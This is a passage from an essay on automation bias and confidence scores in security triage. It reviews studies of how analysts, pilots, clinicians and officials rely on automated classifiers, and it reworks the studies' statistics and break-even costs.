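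Participants who didn't see the confidence score relied on the model about equally whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the score switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. This is how a confidence score is supposed to work, but seeing it didn't make their final answers more accurate.

Working alone, participants were right 65% of the time and the model was right 75% of the time. The model was more accurate than the participants at every level of confidence, so the best policy was to follow it every time, and knowing when it was unsure couldn't help. When the model was very confident, participants usually agreed with it already. The experiment could also have missed a modest improvement, because it had only nine people in each combination of conditions.

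An analyst who sees only the data that a classifier has already used is in a similar position, and a calibrated score may change that analyst's behavior without improving their decisions. Luis has an advantage because he can search the change records. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants such an advantage by withholding marital status from one version of the model and telling them about it. This made no significant difference to how often people followed the model, but omitting marital status had reduced the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. A matching change record, like the one for Luis's file server, is far more informative.

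Rezaeian and colleagues looked for similar effects among 28 clinicians who classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians diagnosed ten images alone and then ten in each of four stages, with more information from the AI at each stage. They saw the AI's probabilities from the second of these stages onward. The researchers counted 90% or above as high confidence and anything lower as low.

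Clinicians trusted low-confidence suggestions slightly less than suggestions with no score, agreed with them slightly less, and took longer over them. Rezaeian and colleagues claim in their abstract that high confidence "substantially increased trust", but the measured increase was about 0.1 points on a five-point scale and wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 percentage points when confidence was high, which they attribute to over-reliance.

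That evidence is weak. The paper reports a much larger drop of 8.7 points for low confidence but gives it a p-value of 0.675, so one figure may be a misprint. The clinicians also went through the stages in the same order, so the effect of the scores is mixed with the effects of practice, tiredness and the other information on the screen. It is more plausible that low scores made clinicians slow down, though the images that confused the AI may have been harder. Low scores could prompt the same caution in a SOC if analysts have time to slow down and don't treat a low score as a reason to close the alert.

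### When a score should improve decisions

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) worked out that a person should follow an AI when its chance of being right, given its confidence, is higher than their own. How much the AI's confidence helps depends on its metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well that confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They measure this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure differs from the AUROC described earlier, which compares attacks with harmless activity.

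Let θ be the AI's accuracy and h the person's. Let a be the share of the AI's right answers on which the person uses their own judgement instead, and b the share of its wrong answers. The accuracy of the two together is then

θ(1 − a) + h × [θa + (1 − θ)b].

The first part counts the right answers that the person accepts from the AI, and the second counts the cases that the person decides correctly without it. For a person who is right 70% of the time and switches at the best possible point, the model gives these results for two hypothetical AIs:

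| | AI's accuracy | Sensitivity | Right answers set aside (a) | Wrong answers set aside (b) | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 75% | 0.92 | 13% | 81% | 86% |
| Second AI | 80% | 0.64 | 9% | 20% | 81% |

The first AI makes more mistakes, but it is a better partner because its low confidence alerts the person to most of them.

The calculation assumes that the person is right 70% of the time even on cases the AI gets wrong. The person might instead be right on 80% of the cases the AI gets right and 40% of the cases it gets wrong. With the first AI, the person's overall accuracy would still be 70%, but combined accuracy at the same switching point would fall from 86% to 81%. This probably happened in Zhang and colleagues' study, where participants struggled with the same cases as the model.

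Li and Steyvers also ran an experiment in which 110 people watched three-second animations of moving dots and named the most common colour. Participants did better when the AI's confidence clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. In some cases, a less accurate AI with more informative confidence led to better decisions than a more accurate one. The same should hold in triage if the tool's confidence is informative and the analyst has independent evidence. Herzog and colleagues' malware tests suggest that many security tools may not provide informative confidence.

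### When overstated confidence helps

People can also rely too little on good advice, and exaggerating its confidence can then improve their decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) demonstrated this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* with four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting income. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then adjust their response. The advice was the average of answers from earlier participants, who stood in for an AI. Although its confidence was roughly calibrated and it was more accurate than the average participant on every task, participants changed their response only about half the time.

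Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict how people would react to advice, then used it to find a more persuasive way to display confidence. Their formula pushed scores towards the ends of the scale without changing which answer the advice favoured. They randomly showed new participants either the original or the exaggerated scores, and the exaggerated scores improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When they repeated two of the tasks in Britain, accuracy was higher with the exaggerated scores, by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The overall improvement across both countries was statistically significant.

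The American gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was correct about 90% and 87% of the time, than for the other two tasks, where it was correct 78% of the time. Persuasion matters mainly when the person and the advice disagree, and one of the two must then be right because there are only two possible answers. People alone dated 64% of the paintings correctly. If their mistakes were independent of the advice's, the advice would be right in about 84% of disagreements. For sarcasm, where people alone were right 73% of the time, the advice would be right in only 57% of disagreements under the same assumption, so persuading people would improve accuracy much less.

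This is compatible with Fregosi and colleagues' result. Exaggerated confidence makes people more likely to follow both right and wrong advice, so it helps only if enough of the advice they would otherwise reject is right. In a SOC, that might be true for a new analyst who ignores a very accurate tool. It is much less likely when Luis disagrees with a score because he has found a matching change record.

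Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test experts, give participants feedback on individual answers, or study how people adapt to exaggerated confidence over time. SOC analysts may use a tool for years. If it gives 0.95 to alerts that should get 0.75, they will probably learn to discount its scores, even when 0.95 is accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that exaggerating confidence can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use. It would also undermine the threshold calculation, because an exaggerated score is no longer the probability of an attack.

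## What studies of security analysts have found

The people in those experiments solved puzzles, dated paintings and read ultrasound images. Security analysts judge alerts for a living and can often look up more evidence, so they may treat a tool's output differently. One randomised trial has tested this on a large group of analysts.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

When employees report a suspicious email, someone in the SOC has to work out whether it is phishing, an attempt to trick the reader into giving up a password or opening something harmful. Microsoft makes an AI agent that goes through these reports first. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested how the agent affects the analysts who use it.

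In the trial, 167 analysts from outside the company each classified 25 emails as malicious or not. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, and expert reviewers had judged 11 of the 93 malicious. For each email, analysts could open a folder containing screenshots, the text, the links and any attachments. They couldn't change an answer after giving it.

Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group saw their emails in random order, with no mention of AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict beside each email and could open a short explanation of it. Their queue began with the five emails the agent had judged malicious. A "blind" group of 59 had a queue in the same order but didn't know an agent had sorted it.

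The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors. In each queue, Bono changed the verdict on one phishing email to "not malicious", with an explanation borrowed from a harmless email, and gave one harmless email a false "malicious" verdict. Each queue had five phishing emails, and the agent appeared to catch four of them. Bono told the analysts who saw verdicts that the agent's malicious verdicts were about 80% correct and its other verdicts about 95% correct, which was true of their queue.

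| Emails in each queue | Mistake | Analysts who saw verdicts | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 phishing, agent right | Missed attack | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| 1 phishing, agent wrong | Missed attack | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| 19 harmless, agent right | False alarm | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| 1 harmless, agent wrong | False alarm | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the phishing emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. But they also raised far fewer false alarms, and they classified about 83% of all emails correctly, compared with 68% for the control group. The two groups caught almost the same share of phishing overall (81% and 82%). The verdicts changed which attacks got through, because a phishing email that fooled the agent was much more likely to fool analysts who had seen its verdict.

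Bono concludes that analysts were "not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". The evidence is weak, because each analyst saw only one false malicious verdict. With groups of this size, the true effect of the verdict could plausibly range from 13 percentage points fewer false alarms to 25 points more.

Bono also notes that analysts who saw verdicts spent longer on each malicious email, 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9. (The paper labels these figures as seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes.) However, four of their five malicious emails came at the start of the queue, when they were still getting used to the task, so they might have been slow on those emails whatever the verdict.

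### How much of this was automation bias?

The order of the emails may also explain part of the 29-point difference in missed attacks. For analysts with a sorted queue, only one of the last 20 emails was phishing, while the control group had five phishing emails spread among 25. People tend to miss a larger share of rare targets. In an experiment that Sawyer and Hancock published in 2018, email attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of messages than when they were more common. The blind group had the sorted queue without the verdicts, so its mistakes would show how much the order mattered, but Bono doesn't report them by type of email.

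Some analysts may also have had good reason to accept the agent's verdicts. In the control group, analysts flagged 83% of the phishing emails that the agent had wrongly cleared and 35% of the harmless ones it had rightly cleared. An analyst's own suspicion therefore multiplied the odds of phishing by only 0.83 / 0.35, or about 2.4. Bono had told the analysts that 5% of cleared emails were malicious, which is odds of 1/19. At 2.4 times those odds, a cleared email that an analyst found suspicious had about an 11% chance of being malicious.

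The trial gave analysts four points for correctly identifying a phishing email and one point for correctly identifying a harmless one, so flagging an email earned more than clearing it only if the probability of phishing was above 20%. An analyst who suspected phishing but put the probability below 20% would have done better to accept the agent's verdict that the email was harmless. In a SOC where a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 9.1%, and a suspicion between 9.1% and 20% would justify escalating. Pay in the trial also depended equally on speed and accuracy, which made a long search less worthwhile.

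The trial measured over-reliance, since analysts accepted wrong verdicts they might otherwise have rejected. It can't show how many skipped the evidence and how many looked at it and decided the agent was more likely to be right.

Real errors might be harder to catch than the planted ones. The control group caught the planted misses about as often as the other phishing emails, which makes sense because the agent had originally classified them correctly. A phishing email that the agent actually misses is more likely to look convincing to a person too.

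The trial also did not test confidence scores for individual emails. Analysts had the same 95% figure for every email the agent cleared, so nothing on the screen pointed them to the doubtful one. A separate score for each email might have done that if the agent had given its mistakes lower scores. If its mistakes had scored as high as its correct decisions, analysts might have checked even less.

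### Should anyone review the emails that the agent clears?

Microsoft's product normally closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono argues that the trial supports this practice because analysts usually agree with the agent about such emails, so showing them has little benefit. But the analysts who saw the verdicts caught 54% of the planted misses, and they would have caught none if the emails had been closed automatically.

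Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. Suppose the agent has cleared 20 emails, of which 19 are harmless and one is phishing. The results below are calculated from the trial's error rates, with the harm of each false alarm set at 1 and the harm of each missed attack set at 4, 10 or 20.

| What happens to the 20 emails | False alarms | Missed attacks | Cost if a miss is 4 | Cost if a miss is 10 | Cost if a miss is 20 |
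|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts review them without verdicts | 6.65 | 0.17 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Analysts review them with verdicts | 2.66 | 0.46 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| The agent closes them | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 |

Showing analysts the verdict avoids about 4 false alarms but adds 0.29 missed attacks, so it helps unless a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Closing the emails automatically avoids another 2.7 false alarms but misses another 0.54 attacks, so it is better only if a miss is less than about 5 times as bad. The trial's scoring treats a miss as four times as bad, which makes automatic closure slightly better than review. At ten times as bad, having analysts review the emails with the verdicts showing is better.

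These break-even points are rough. Chance variation in the missed attacks alone could put the first anywhere from about 9 to 32, and the order of the queue may have affected the error rates.

The table also leaves out analysts' time. At 1.8 minutes each, reviewing 20 cleared emails takes 36 minutes, or about 67 minutes for every extra attack caught. If a false alarm wastes 15 minutes of somebody's time, those 36 minutes equal 2.4 more false alarms, and the break-even point for automatic closure rises from about 5 to about 9.

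The case for automatic closure is stronger when attacks are rarer. About 12% of the emails in Microsoft's original set were malicious. If the agent had 80% precision and recall on such a mix, about one in 37 cleared emails would be phishing, instead of one in 20. The break-even point would be about 9 before counting analysts' time and about 18 after, assuming analysts made mistakes at the same rates. Bono's recommendation could therefore be right for many SOCs. Whether it is depends on how often the agent misses an attack and how much harm a miss does, neither of which can be inferred from analysts' tendency to agree with the agent.

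The same results cast doubt on the review that would remain. Analysts who saw the verdicts corrected 46% of the false malicious verdicts but also dismissed 12% of the phishing emails the agent had caught, so rejecting the agent's advice was not in itself a sign of good judgement. For the five flagged emails in each queue, that means 0.46 fewer false alarms and 0.48 more missed attacks on average. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, these analysts would have done less harm by accepting every malicious verdict. However, the numbers are small enough that chance could have reversed this result, and an analyst at work could ask the sender or recipient about the email.

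Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute. Automatic closure accounts for about 83% of that gain. The 6.5 figure also depends on the agent making no mistakes, as was the case on the original 93 emails. With the planted error rate and 20% of emails malicious, the figure falls to 3.1.

One of Bono's research questions was whether recall would stay close to that of manual work, for example within 3 percentage points. Average recall was 70% with the planted errors and automatic closure, compared with 79% in the control group. Adjusting for analysts' experience reduced the difference to 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a larger fall, so it doesn't show that recall stayed within 3 points.

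### AI tools on live tickets

In field studies, analysts deal with real alerts, but there is usually no independent record of which alerts were attacks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked GPT-4 over ten months. The study was a collaboration between CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and eSentire, which runs a SOC for other organisations. The analysts mostly asked the model to explain technical records, such as an unfamiliar command, or to improve a piece of writing. Conversations were usually one to three questions long.

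Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used GPT-4 to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves, but the setup made any other use difficult. GPT-4 couldn't reach eSentire's systems or the internet, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it had little basis for a verdict on a customer's alert. The analysts were volunteers, and a few of them asked a large share of the questions.

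An explanation can also determine an analyst's decision without explicitly classifying the alert. For example, if GPT-4 wrongly describes a command as routine maintenance, the analyst may close the alert because of that description. The study covers the questions analysts asked but not what they did with the answers, so it can't show how often this happened.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI "companion" that gathers evidence for a ticket and drafts the closing report. Two doctoral students built it after joining a large university's SOC as tier-1 analysts. The companion could look things up but couldn't change anything, and analysts still closed every ticket themselves. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

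Analysts kept all or part of the companion's text on 98 of those tickets (91%) but kept its verdict on only 72 (67%). The breakdown below follows from the totals Banstola and colleagues published.

| Companion's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts overruled 8 of the 30 malicious verdicts and none of the 38 benign ones. This resembles the Microsoft trial, where seeing a benign verdict had the clearest effect on analysts' decisions. But nobody independently checked these tickets, so every benign verdict may have been correct. If 5% had been wrong, about two of the 38 would have been missed attacks, and the table could look the same. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the companion and may have avoided the hardest ones.

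Of the 26 uncertain verdicts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one rule, which detects a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use this service, but so do students, and the university has many students who run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the companion did not have this information, so they were right to combine its output with a base rate.

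On 26 tickets, however, they deleted the companion's statement of uncertainty before filing a benign report. A supervisor reading one of those reports would not see that uncertainty, and any study that relied only on closing reports would miss the disagreement.

Analysts hardly used the companion at first. They distrusted its written summaries of what other tools had found, even when the summaries were correct, because a language model can make up results. About four weeks in, Banstola and colleagues added screenshots of the original results. Analysts had used the companion on only three tickets before that change, but in the last four weeks they used it on about 48% of all the SOC's tickets. Other changes, including a new report layout, may have contributed.

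A genuine screenshot shows that a lookup took place, but the companion can still look up the wrong thing or misread the result. In one ticket, an alert mentioned known malware as background. The companion looked up the malware and reported it as though it were on the university's computer, although nothing connected it to that computer. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

Another analyst asked the companion where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the companion had invented it. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. It shows that analysts noticed some errors, but they sent the companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. Near the end of the study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

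Analysts reused more of a draft when they had written the companion's instructions themselves. The median similarity between draft and final report was 98% with an analyst's own instructions and 70% with the original instructions. Banstola and colleagues connect this with growing trust. The drafts may also have been better, or in a format the analyst liked.

Analysts seem to have come to trust CyberAlly, an AI assistant that *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) presents as a case study, in a similar way. They first checked all of its suggestions by hand. As it proved accurate, they began to step in only when they thought it necessary. The paper treats this as sensible adaptation to a reliable tool. But analysts usually can't see the tool's missed attacks as easily as its false alarms, so the accuracy they observe is a weak reason to check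 it less.

### What analysts report about AI errors

Analysts worry about relying too much on AI. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks or analysing incidents. Although false positives have long been the main complaint in SOCs, these practitioners were more concerned that colleagues who delegated work to a language model would miss real attacks.

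Several participants had seen models fail because they lacked information about the organization. One SOC manager's model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft, because they were large encrypted transfers and the model had no information about the backup schedule. Luis avoided the same mistake by checking the change records.

Not everyone wanted a person to check each decision. One analyst argued that acting too late was riskier than acting on a wrong verdict, because an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees already used a language model to triage alerts about accounts that appeared to log in from two distant places within a short time.

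The interviews may overstate concern about over-reliance, because Thurner and colleagues presented it to participants as one of five risks to rate. Participants may also have exaggerated how thoroughly they validate a model's output, as Thurner and colleagues warn.

People also raise similar worries unprompted. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work. In those posts, 55 of 58 opinions about reliability were negative, but 54 of 64 opinions about efficiency were positive. Only five posts described letting language models handle whole classes of routine work without human review.

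Some posts report time savings that are hard to reconcile with careful checking. One senior analyst wrote that a language model had cut the average triage time from about 45 minutes to less than 2, but also insisted on verifying the model's work. Two minutes leaves little time for verification, unless most of the original 45 were spent gathering evidence or waiting in a queue. Another poster's team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting its model as dealing with incidents. Nath and colleagues couldn't confirm who any of the posters were, and Reddit users may be more interested in new technology than most analysts are.

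Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed 28 cybersecurity professionals at 26 organisations and presented the results in August 2026 at SOUPS, a conference on usable security. Banstola and colleagues summarise the findings as substantial use of language models alongside concerns about reliability, the work of verification, data leaks and a lack of guidance from employers.

Analysts who worry about AI errors may still miss them. In a survey published by Swimlane, which sells security automation, analysts said they could spot mistakes made by AI, but they can only judge this from the mistakes they later learned about. In Bono's trial, almost half of the analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict accepted it, and the task gave them no way to learn afterwards that it was wrong.

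In the SANS survey, two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had misled them. In another survey, reported in ITPro's *Cyber professionals are flocking to AI tools*, nine in ten respondents said that actions recommended by AI had led to wrong outcomes. Half said their organisation held the human decision-makers responsible when this happened. Respondents under more stress also spent longer deciding when to trust AI output, though the survey can't show which caused the other.

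These results don't strictly contradict Swimlane's. The respondents who reported being misled had eventually found out, and some may now be better at noticing errors. But a survey can count only the mistakes respondents know about. To measure how many they miss, researchers have to know the right answers in advance.

### Smaller experiments

A few other experiments on security tasks did have known answers or reference material, but they didn't test confidence scores. Layman and Roden (2023) asked two groups of people to judge simulated intrusion alarms, with a false alarm rate of 50% for one group and 86% for the other. The group with more false alarms had 47% lower median precision and took 40% longer, but detected real attacks about as well as the other group.

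The larger share of false alarms could have lowered precision by itself, even if it didn't wear people down or change how well they judged alarms. If people in both groups escalated 80% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms, their precision would be 80% when half of the alarms were real and 39% when only 14% were, a fall of about half. The longer times are better evidence that false alarms affected how people worked. A short experiment also can't reproduce the effects of months of alert fatigue.

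Kramer and colleagues (2025) studied summaries of security incidents with 18 analysts and 50 real cases. Banstola and colleagues report that summaries written entirely by a language model often left out critical details or introduced errors, while summaries that analysts wrote with a model took less effort and were more consistent. Eighteen people are too few to say much about differences between analysts. Summaries also differ from confidence scores in that they give analysts a full text to edit and compare with the case file.

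### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have varied the confidence score shown to working security analysts while keeping the rest of the alert the same. Chowdhury and Tanvir say there are few studies of how such signals affect escalation decisions, and their own test used software in place of analysts. Bono's trial used real analysts but gave them verdicts without individual scores. Fregosi and colleagues varied the displayed confidence, but their participants were solving logic puzzles.

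A better trial would show every analyst the same alerts, with known outcomes, in the same order, and assign the confidence scores at random. For an attack that the tool wrongly labeled benign, some analysts would see 95% confidence in that verdict, some would see 60%, and some would see the verdict alone. The researchers would also record which logs and records each analyst opened, to help distinguish analysts who never checked the evidence from those who checked it and still agreed with the tool.

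The trial would need many more observations than Bono's. Suppose 17% of analysts miss an attack when they see a low score and 27% miss it when they see a high one. If each analyst saw one such attack, each group would need about 265 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting several errors in each queue would reduce the number of people needed, but too many would make the tool look unreliable and change how analysts treat it.

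Realistic studies are also difficult to run. In a working SOC, real attacks may be one alert in thousands, so a study that matched that rate would require analysts to review thousands of harmless alerts for each planted attack. Researchers can't safely put false scores on live attacks unless a second team handles the same alerts. They could instead add simulated attacks to the normal queue over several months, which would also show whether analysts check alerts less as their trust in the scores grows.

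It is hard to say how much of a SOC's work a tool could safely take over. Ndichu and colleagues conclude from their review that research doesn't yet support leaving security-critical decisions entirely to AI. Most of the studies they reviewed cover tools that act alone or add information for an analyst, and very few cover analysts and tools that adapt to each other over time.

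## What human oversight of classifiers achieves in other fields

Pilots, doctors and civil servants also review automated judgements, and researchers have studied some of these groups for decades. Several of the experiments compare how people do the same task with and without the tool, a comparison missing from most research on security analysts.

### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known cockpit experiment. Eighty students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid sometimes made mistakes, but that the gauges and map were always right.

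According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, the aid was right about 88 of 100 events. It failed to flag six, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag (omission errors), compared with 3% for students working without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (commission errors).

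| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 where it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid did more good than harm overall. But students without it correctly handled nearly all of the 12 events where the aid failed, and only 82% of the other 88. The 12 may have been easier, and some were scored more leniently, because any response to an event the aid had missed counted as noticing it. The experiment shows what people lose when a tool fails on problems they could have solved themselves. Analysts lose less by deferring to a security tool if the attacks it misses mostly look harmless to them too.

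The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% when the true figure was 94%. Excessive trust in the aid therefore doesn't explain their errors.

In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs to test whether another person would help. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the individuals. Telling students that they had to verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining both kinds of error beforehand cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on missed events.

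Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone wasn't enough to justify doing so.

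Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that pilots describing their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected cues that hadn't been there. An analyst could make the same kind of error in a closing note by listing a confirming log entry that they expected but never saw.

### Clinicians with wrong advice

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies, focusing on software that advises clinicians. Only four had comparable figures on wrong advice. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) gives the totals. Clinicians made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%) when the software gave wrong advice, and in 172 of 407 (42%) without the software. The review's headline figure of a 26% higher risk of error is a relative increase, and the absolute difference is about 12 percentage points.

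In four other studies, clinicians gave up a correct answer after consulting the software in 6% to 11% of cases. Those percentages are of all cases, including ones where the clinician was wrong to begin with, so the share of correct answers lost was higher. In one of the studies, clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before using an information system and 50% afterwards. Despite this large net gain, they changed 7% of all answers from right to wrong, which is about a quarter of the answers they originally had right.

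The effect looks much larger in an experiment that Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). In it, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones.

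Nobody in this experiment worked without suggestions, so correct suggestions may have raised accuracy and account for part of the gap. A wrong category on the radiologists' scale of suspicion doesn't always mean a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the figures can't be applied directly to practice because the system was simulated.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested a real AI product. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without the software and again six weeks later with it. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each a score from 10 to 100. Of the 14 cancers that it missed, readers detected a median of 71% without it and 39% with it. Of 14 harmless mammograms that it wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared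 a median of 21% without it and 39% with it.

False alarms therefore didn't mislead these readers, and low scores may even have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one harmless mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. When the software marked three areas with scores of 10 to 35, only two readers marked anything. But all the readers worked without AI first. If they had simply become more reluctant to call patients back by the second round, they would have shown the same pattern of missing more cancers and clearing more harmless cases.

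Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the software had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Detection fell much more, by 32 percentage points, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless.

False alarms can still mislead less experienced staff. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for weak, bulging arteries. When the AI falsely marked one, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans unremarkable, down from 63% without the AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each group gave only 30 ratings with the AI and 30 without, so the exact figures are uncertain.

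There is less evidence from routine care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

### Telling automation bias from anchoring

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately. They asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the specialists repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second time limit.

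An estimate of the share of tumour cells counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share, because one genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias when a specialist's estimate was correct at first but became incorrect after the specialist saw an incorrect AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 include images where the AI was right, so the rate among images where it was wrong must have been higher.

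They counted anchoring as any shift towards the AI's estimate, whether or not it crossed the 25% line. On average,

final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate.

A specialist who first estimated 10% and then saw a score of 30% would typically settle near 20%. This is anchoring but not automation bias, because the verdict doesn't change.

Moving halfway towards a second opinion is sensible if it is as good as the first, so the 0.44 doesn't measure error. Some of it might not be due to the AI's influence. Both the AI's estimate and a specialist's fresh look at the image tend to follow the true figure, so they would be correlated even if the specialist ignored the AI. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the shift, and how many of the 38 reversals, would have happened anyway.

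The AI reduced the average error in specialists' estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12. But when specialists moved their estimates across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, they went from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. That difference could be due to chance, but a tool can improve estimates on average without improving decisions that depend on a threshold. SOCs also use thresholds, so a more accurate score won't necessarily lead to better escalations.

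### Officials, stereotypes and a wrongful arrest

Public-sector experiments have found less automation bias. In a paper first published in 2022, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported three Dutch experiments in which people made a school staffing decision with advice from an algorithm or a human expert. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. None found that people followed the algorithm more than the expert.

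Alon-Barkat and Busuioc test for automation bias more narrowly than the cockpit experiments did. They would find none if people followed wrong advice from an algorithm and from an expert equally often, but in the simulator, following the algorithm's wrong advice would still have counted as a commission error.

The second experiment did find selective adherence, meaning that people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. The civil servants didn't show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits, had made them more alert to discrimination. An analyst who already distrusts logins from a certain country might also accept a high score for one more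 readily, though nobody seems to have tested this in a SOC.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) studied a task closer to triage, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile with suggestions from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to AI could therefore make some people defer to it more. But the participants were members of the public, and trained analysts may all be at the knowledgeable end of the range.

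Detroit police treated a face-recognition match as conclusive in one well-documented case. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. As Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that June, the state police had run a still from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which matched it to Williams's driving licence photograph. The state police report said in capital letters that the match was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest.

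Detectives then showed six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had watched the video but hadn't seen the theft. She picked Williams. Face-recognition software searches for people who resemble the person in the footage, so someone working from the same footage was likely to choose the same face. Treating her choice as independent confirmation was the mistake Luis would make if he counted the outside address as new evidence when the classifier had already used it. The police hadn't asked Williams where he was at the time of the theft, although he had posted a video online that could have served as an alibi. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

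This arrest shows that a written warning on the output can fail even when the stakes are high and nobody has to decide within minutes. We can't tell from one case how often police treat leads as identifications.

### When people catch a tool's errors, or overrule it wrongly

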